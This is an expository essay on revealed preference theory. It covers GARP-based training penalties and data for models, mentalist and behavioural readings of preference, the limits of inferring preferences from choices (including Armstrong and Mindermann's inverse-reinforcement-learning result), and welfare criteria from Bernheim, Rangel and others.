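Andrews proposes penalising the gap between a model's efficiency index and 1. This needs no human labels, because a computer can generate the budgets and check the answers. He suggests varying the setting, from groceries to retirement savings, while keeping the model in one role within each batch of questions.

He also notes that the existing tests use two goods and few budgets, and expects the penalty to have more effect in richer settings. Crawford and Tian's theorem implies that those settings should mainly add budgets. With twenty goods and only a few budgets, even random answers would rarely incur a penalty. The penalty can't distinguish a thoughtful chooser from one that always splits its money equally, so a model trained on it alone could learn the equal split.

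Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) raise other objections in *GARP-EFM*. The penalty could disrupt training in unexpected ways, and someone has to choose its weight. They also cite Nitsch and colleagues (2022), who found the efficiency index highly sensitive to how the experimenter measures it.

They use GARP to produce training data instead. Their model, Chronos-2, forecasts time series and is not a language model. They simulated 50,000 consumers, each with 50 purchases of three goods. The program drew each purchase at random and kept it only if the consumer's list still satisfied GARP. By Afriat's theorem, every finished list fits some utility function, so the program doesn't have to specify one.

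Aguiar and Kashaev tested the trained model on the same 154 people as Dembo and colleagues. Given a person's first 35 choices and the upcoming prices, it predicted the next choice with 31% less error than the original Chronos-2, and the next 5, 10 or 15 choices with 17–18% less. Predictions improved even though only 20 of these people satisfied GARP themselves.

The comparison with the original model doesn't isolate the effect of GARP. The model also learned from the simulated purchases that spending always adds up to the budget, which would help with any choices of this type. Training a second copy on random purchases that use up the budget, without the GARP filter, would separate the two effects.

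## Whether a fitted utility function says anything about motives or welfare

Aguiar and Kashaev simulated consumers without preferences by generating random purchases and keeping only those that satisfied GARP. By Afriat's theorem, some utility function still fits each consumer's purchases. For real shoppers too, the theorem supports only the claim that they chose *as if* they were maximising such a function.

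Economists usually want to draw stronger conclusions than Afriat's theorem supports. Cara bought (3, 3) when (4, 1) was cheaper, and three such conclusions about her each need an extra premise.

| Conclusion | Extra premise |
|---|---|
| Cara prefers (3, 3) to (4, 1). | Her purchases came from a ranking that she has. |
| She will follow this ranking in new situations. | Whatever produced her purchases will work the same way there. |
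| She is better off with (3, 3). | What she chooses is what is good for her. |

### Patterns in choices or states of mind

The first conclusion depends on what a preference is. On the *behavioural* reading, "Cara prefers (3, 3)" only describes what she chooses or would choose. On the *mentalist* reading, the sentence attributes to her a state of mind that leads her to choose (3, 3). The philosopher Daniel Hausman takes this state to be a total comparative evaluation, a judgement that one option is better than the other when everything relevant is taken into account.

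Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended an uncompromising behavioural view in 2008. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, separate two claims that such a view conflates: that economists should use only choices as evidence, and that economic theories are about nothing but choices. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. Archaeologists, for example, have only pots and ruins as evidence, but their theories are about how people lived.

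On the behavioural reading, an economist can accept that shoppers have minds and still leave open the mental causes of their choices. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, points out that people choose out of habit, impulse, duty or long deliberation, and that economists have applied the same theory to rats and pigeons. Leaving the mental causes open lets economists use one theory for all these cases.

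Thoma also argues that the preferences in economic models are too detailed to be ordinary desires. Suppose Rosa drinks coffee for the taste, but drinks tea before an important meeting to keep calm. A consistent ranking must distinguish coffee before a meeting from coffee on a quiet day. But on a quiet day Rosa simply wants coffee, without thinking about meetings.

Dietrich and List defend mentalism by comparing economics with physics. Physicists accept that electrons exist because their best theories require them. The best theories of choice require something that functions as preferences and beliefs, so economists should provisionally accept that these exist. A state counts as a preference because it motivates action in the right way, whatever happens in the brain. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, replies to Thoma that this kind of mentalism is just as general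 as the behavioural reading. Rosa's preference could be the whole mechanism that leads her to choose coffee on some days and tea on others, even if she is never aware of all of it.

Beck also sets out two older objections to the behavioural reading.

- *Choices depend on beliefs.* Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because he thinks it is avocado. Anyone who infers that he likes wasabi will predict his next meal badly. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that economists must describe options in a way that fits the chooser's beliefs, but denies that this commits them to anything about motives.
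- *A choice can't cause itself.* If a preference is just a pattern of choices, it seems unable to explain them. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that an explanation can work by bringing many separate facts under one pattern, without naming a cause.

In *Preferences: neither behavioural nor mental*, Guala (2019) rejects both the behavioural and the mental readings of preferences. He treats preferences as dispositions to choose that depend on beliefs and may have many different causes.

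Part of this dispute is about words. If an observer knew what someone would choose from every possible set, and the choices were consistent, exactly one ranking would fit them. Dietrich and List allow that the question of what the ranking "really" is might then be mainly metaphysical. But receipts record only some of a shopper's choices, and many rankings fit them. Whether economists may also ask shoppers for their reasons is then a practical question, and the mentalists have the better case, because a second source of evidence can distinguish between explanations that fit the same receipts. Afriat's theorem gives no reason against using one.

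### The guest who will not take the last apple

In an example Amartya Sen published in 1993, a guest takes an apple from a bowl of two but takes nothing if only one is left. She chooses an apple over nothing in the first case and nothing over an apple in the second, which violates the weak axiom. In Dietrich and List's version, the guest is offered a large, a medium and a small apple and takes the medium one. If the large one is gone, she takes the small one. At home she would take the largest. No ranking of the apples fits her choices as a guest, but they aren't irrational, because she is being polite.

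The usual reply is to describe the guest's options more fully. Taking an apple and leaving one for someone else is a different option from taking the last apple. A guest who prefers the first to taking nothing, and taking nothing to the second, is consistent.

But the same move can explain away anyone's inconsistent choices. Ben bought (1, 3) in week 1 and (3, 1) in week 2, each time passing up the other bundle, which was cheaper. If the observer treats "(3, 1) in week 1" and "(3, 1) in week 2" as different options, the contradiction disappears, because Ben chose only the second, which wasn't available in week 1.

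An observer can make any list of choices satisfy GARP by replacing each bundle x in observation i with the pair (x, i). Observation i then compares only pairs labelled i, and the shopper chose only one of those. No revealed preference leads from one chosen pair to another, so no cycle can form. If the observer may redescribe options freely, no choice can violate GARP, so the fitted function has no implications for week 3.

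The observer therefore needs a rule for which differences count. Thoma proposes that a description of the options must fit what the chooser believes about them, and must include any feature the chooser perceives that would change the choice. Beck objects that a feature changes someone's choice only if it matters to their motives, so the second condition indirectly refers to motives. He says this rule then differs only in terminology from one that refers openly to preferences.

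More practically, the second condition may be too permissive. If Ben bought apples in week 2 because they were nearest the door, then under this condition "nearest the door" becomes part of the description, and his choices count as consistent.

A redescription of a choice is justified by what it predicts about other choices. Politeness and a private rule against emptying bowls both fit the guest's choices at dinner. If she is being polite, she should take the last apple when she is alone in the kitchen, but if she is following the rule, she should leave it. Observing her there could distinguish the two explanations.

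### Orderly choices that come from something else

Economists use the second conclusion, about new situations, the most. Beck quotes Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel's description of the normal practice, which is to choose a family of utility functions, estimate which member fits the observed choices, and predict that the person will maximise it elsewhere. This works only if the process that produced the old choices would also maximise that function in the new situation.

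In 1962 Gary Becker showed that orderly demand can come from households that maximise nothing. Suppose many shoppers each pick a point at random on each of Ben's two budget lines, with every point equally likely. Their average purchase is the midpoint of each line, (3½, 1¾) in week 1 and (1¾, 3½) in week 2. These bundles also maximise apples times bread on those lines. When a good becomes more expensive, the average shopper buys less of it only because the budget line has moved. Habit can have a similar effect, since a household that wants to repeat last week's purchase must cut back if it can no longer afford it.

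Becker's argument is strongest for averages, because an individual random shopper will sometimes violate GARP. But individuals can also be consistent without weighing their options. In a footnote to *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim (2008) mentions people who choose by working down a checklist. Their choices satisfy the weak axiom, so some utility function fits them.

Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, give an example where the fitted function would mislead. An employer always picks the top file in a pile without reading any of them. He receives the files of candidates A and B in alphabetical order and picks A, so an observer wrongly concludes that he prefers A. The observer's utility function will fit the employer's choices as long as the files are in alphabetical order, but it will predict the wrong choice if someone reverses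 them.

Calling the pattern a preference doesn't prevent this failure. If an observer sees Rosa only on quiet days, a function that always ranks coffee above tea fits every observed choice. The behavioural reader then has an accurate summary of her past choices, while the mentalist has a false account of what produced them, as Beck points out. But both will expect her to drink coffee before her next meeting. Observers can avoid this error by varying whatever a rival explanation depends on, such as the order of the files or the day's appointments.

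Some of these rival procedures have observable effects on choices. Rubinstein and Salant describe a traveller who first rules out any hotel if another has more stars and a lower price, then applies a more complicated rule to the rest. Suppose hotel B beats hotel C on both counts. With all three hotels on offer, the traveller rules out C and picks A, but with only A and C, the traveller picks C. These choices violate the weak axiom, but they aren't arbitrary. Adding B moved the choice from C to A, a third hotel, so the procedure implies that the traveller will never pick C when B is available, which an observer can test. Manzini and Mariotti, in *Consumer choice and revealed bounded rationality*, derive tests similar in kind to GARP for two other procedures, using data on what consumers buy.

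### Preferences and mistakes

An observer who allows for people's mistakes can infer what they want from their choices only by assuming something about how they err. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a version of this for inverse reinforcement learning, where a machine tries to infer what a person wants by watching them.

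"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" assumes that a machine inferring a person's preferences already has a full description of what the person would do in every situation, so more observation can't help. The machine models this behaviour with a *reward function*, which describes what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. The paper's first theorem is that every reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof uses a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants. Local non-satiation doesn't rule out such a planner, because it restricts only what people want and not how they act on it.

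The result means that, whatever the machine does on the person's behalf, some reward function that fits their behaviour makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. They prove that, in any reasonable programming language, these three explanations are among the simplest:

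- The person wants nothing in particular and behaves this way regardless.
- The person wants only to do whatever they in fact do, and succeeds.
- The person wants to avoid doing whatever they in fact do, and always fails.

The first two resemble the constant utility function and Reny's function that gives 1 to chosen bundles and 0 to the rest.

They also prove that reversing both the utility function and the choice rule in an explanation barely changes its simplicity. Someone who maximises Cara's utility function U buys the same bundles as someone whose true utility is −U and who always picks the worst affordable option. Rubinstein and Salant make the same point with a person who consistently minimises their own happiness. That person's choices are perfectly consistent, but the fitted function is the exact opposite of what they want.

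Armstrong and Mindermann also claim, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation of human behaviour is more complex than these absurd ones. One of their arguments uses an experiment in which people's offers for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account of human bias would have to include the size of this effect for each good. The argument is plausible but informal. The result about reversed explanations doesn't depend on it, and is enough to show that we can't use simplicity to tell a preference from its opposite.

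In practice, observers rely on assumptions about error that choices alone can't confirm. Chambers and colleagues, for example, assume that people pick the better option more often than the worse one. If someone usually picked the worse option, their estimate would converge to the reverse of that person's true preference. Another common assumption is that people choose each option with a probability proportional to e raised to its value. This allows for random mistakes but not systematic ones. Under this assumption, a smoker who tries to quit and fails every day looks like someone who wants to smoke.

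Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing premises *normative assumptions*, and note that people must share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is acting irrationally. We can reasonably assume that a person who buys apples every week doesn't hate them, but we base this on knowledge about people that the receipts don't contain.

### From choice to welfare

Sunstein (2020), in an article also called *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, takes from Bernheim three premises that connect choice with welfare: people are the best judges of their own well-being, coherent and stable preferences govern those judgements, and those preferences guide their choices. Sunstein notes that all three might be false.

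Bernheim shows that consistent choices may be no guide to well-being even if the person makes no mistakes. In his example, someone divides a sum of money with a partner and feels guilty about choosing an unfair split. Write the person's well-being from option x as

f(x) − α × (the virtue of the most virtuous option available − the virtue of x),

where f(x) is the pleasure x brings and α is the weight of guilt. Suppose Tess has 100 to divide. Her pleasure equals the money she keeps, an equal split has a virtue of 1, keeping everything has a virtue of 0, and α is 1,000.

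| What happens | Pleasure | Guilt | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tess chooses the equal split | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Tess chooses to keep everything | 100 | 1,000 | −900 |
| Someone else gives Tess everything | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Tess always chooses the equal split, so her choices pass every test, but she would be happiest if someone else gave her all the money. Letting her choose whether to hand over the decision doesn't reveal this, because she would feel responsible for the result. Guilt alone determines her choices, so they don't reflect the pleasure that determines how well off she ends up. This is another drawback of redescription, because once an option's value may depend on what else was available, as it did for the polite guest, choices no longer identify well-being.

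Bernheim and Rangel, in *Beyond revealed preference* (2009), respond by defining welfare in terms of choice. In their framework, x is better than y for a person if the person never chooses y when x is available. Bernheim gives three possible reasons for deferring to choice: choices may be good proxies for well-being, a general policy of deference may lead to better government, or choice may deserve respect in itself. The last reason doesn't require the chooser to have a ranking in mind.

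This criterion works for inconsistent choosers because, under weak assumptions, its rankings never form a cycle. If it ranked x above y, y above z, and z above x, any choice from all three would contradict one of those rankings. This argument requires a choice from all three together, which receipts may not record. In the earlier example with three goods, the shopper never had a budget that allowed a choice among all three bundles. Applied to those receipts alone, the criterion does form a cycle, ranking each bundle above the next and the last above the first.

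Bernheim and Rangel prove that any criterion that ranks more options than theirs must sometimes overrule a choice. This is the main attraction of their criterion, but it also gives rise to the two main objections.

The first objection is that the criterion often gives no answer. Pia bought each of her two bundles when the other was cheaper, so the criterion can't rank them, whereas Lanier and Quah's robust preference ranks (4, 8) first. Its answers also depend on which choices count. Suppose the polite guest always avoids the largest apple on offer at dinner. Applied only to those choices, the criterion ranks the large apple worst for her, but it can't rank any of the apples if her choices at home count too.

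The second objection is that the criterion endorses consistent mistakes. If Sam always chooses wasabi after mistaking it for avocado, the criterion ranks wasabi higher. An analyst could leave out choices made under a false belief, but would need evidence other than choices to identify them.

Other economists try to correct for mistakes and recover what people would choose without them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this assumes a rational agent inside each person, whose preferences are merely distorted by psychological errors. Sugden proposes judging policies by the opportunities they give people instead. Bernheim (2021), in *In defense of behavioral welfare economics*, answers Sugden's criticisms and argues that the opportunity approach also has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem gives the critics some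 support, since it implies that choices alone can't separate the inner preferences from the errors, but it doesn't rule out such preferences.

Some of this disagreement is about the word "welfare". Someone who defines welfare by choice and someone who defines it by happiness could agree on every fact about Tess. They would still disagree about whether a planner should give her the equal split she would choose or the money that would make her happier. That disagreement is about values, and neither a definition nor more evidence can settle it.

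### Welfare conclusions from the revealed ranking alone

Even assuming that people are better off with what they choose, relying on one fitted utility function can lead to wrong conclusions about their welfare, because other functions fit the same choices equally well and may rank some options differently. It is safer to use only the comparisons that the choices imply.

Rankings revealed by purchases can support conclusions about more than one person. Suppose Cara has (4, 1) and Uma has (3, 3). Cara's receipts show that she prefers (3, 3). Uma once bought (4, 1) for 13 at prices (3, 1), when (3, 3) would have cost 12, so she prefers (4, 1). Swapping would make both better off by their own rankings, under any locally non-satiated utility functions that fit their purchases. The observer can conclude this without comparing Cara's gain with Uma's.

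Chambers and Echenique extend this to any division of goods among any number of people. A division is *Pareto efficient* if no other division of the same goods would make someone better off and nobody worse off. They prove that a division is efficient for some increasing, concave utility functions that fit the data if and only if no other division beats it on the comparisons that follow from revealed preferences, from more being better, and from mixtures. They apply the same method to the question of whether the people who gain from a policy could compensate those who lose. The comparisons are few, so the observer can often say only that a division may be efficient. Two divisions may each be efficient under some fitting utility functions even when no single set of functions makes both efficient.

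Some welfare comparisons never appear in anyone's choices. In a game that Rubinstein and Salant describe, two people each choose between options a and b. Both would most like to choose a together, and would rather choose b together than choose differently. Their choices can show that each prefers to match the other. But neither controls what the other does, so neither ever chooses between "both a" and "both b". An observer would have to ask them which of these outcomes is better for them. *How mindless is standard economics really?* argues similarly, against Gul and Pesendorfer, that standard economics has content that no choice procedure could reveal.
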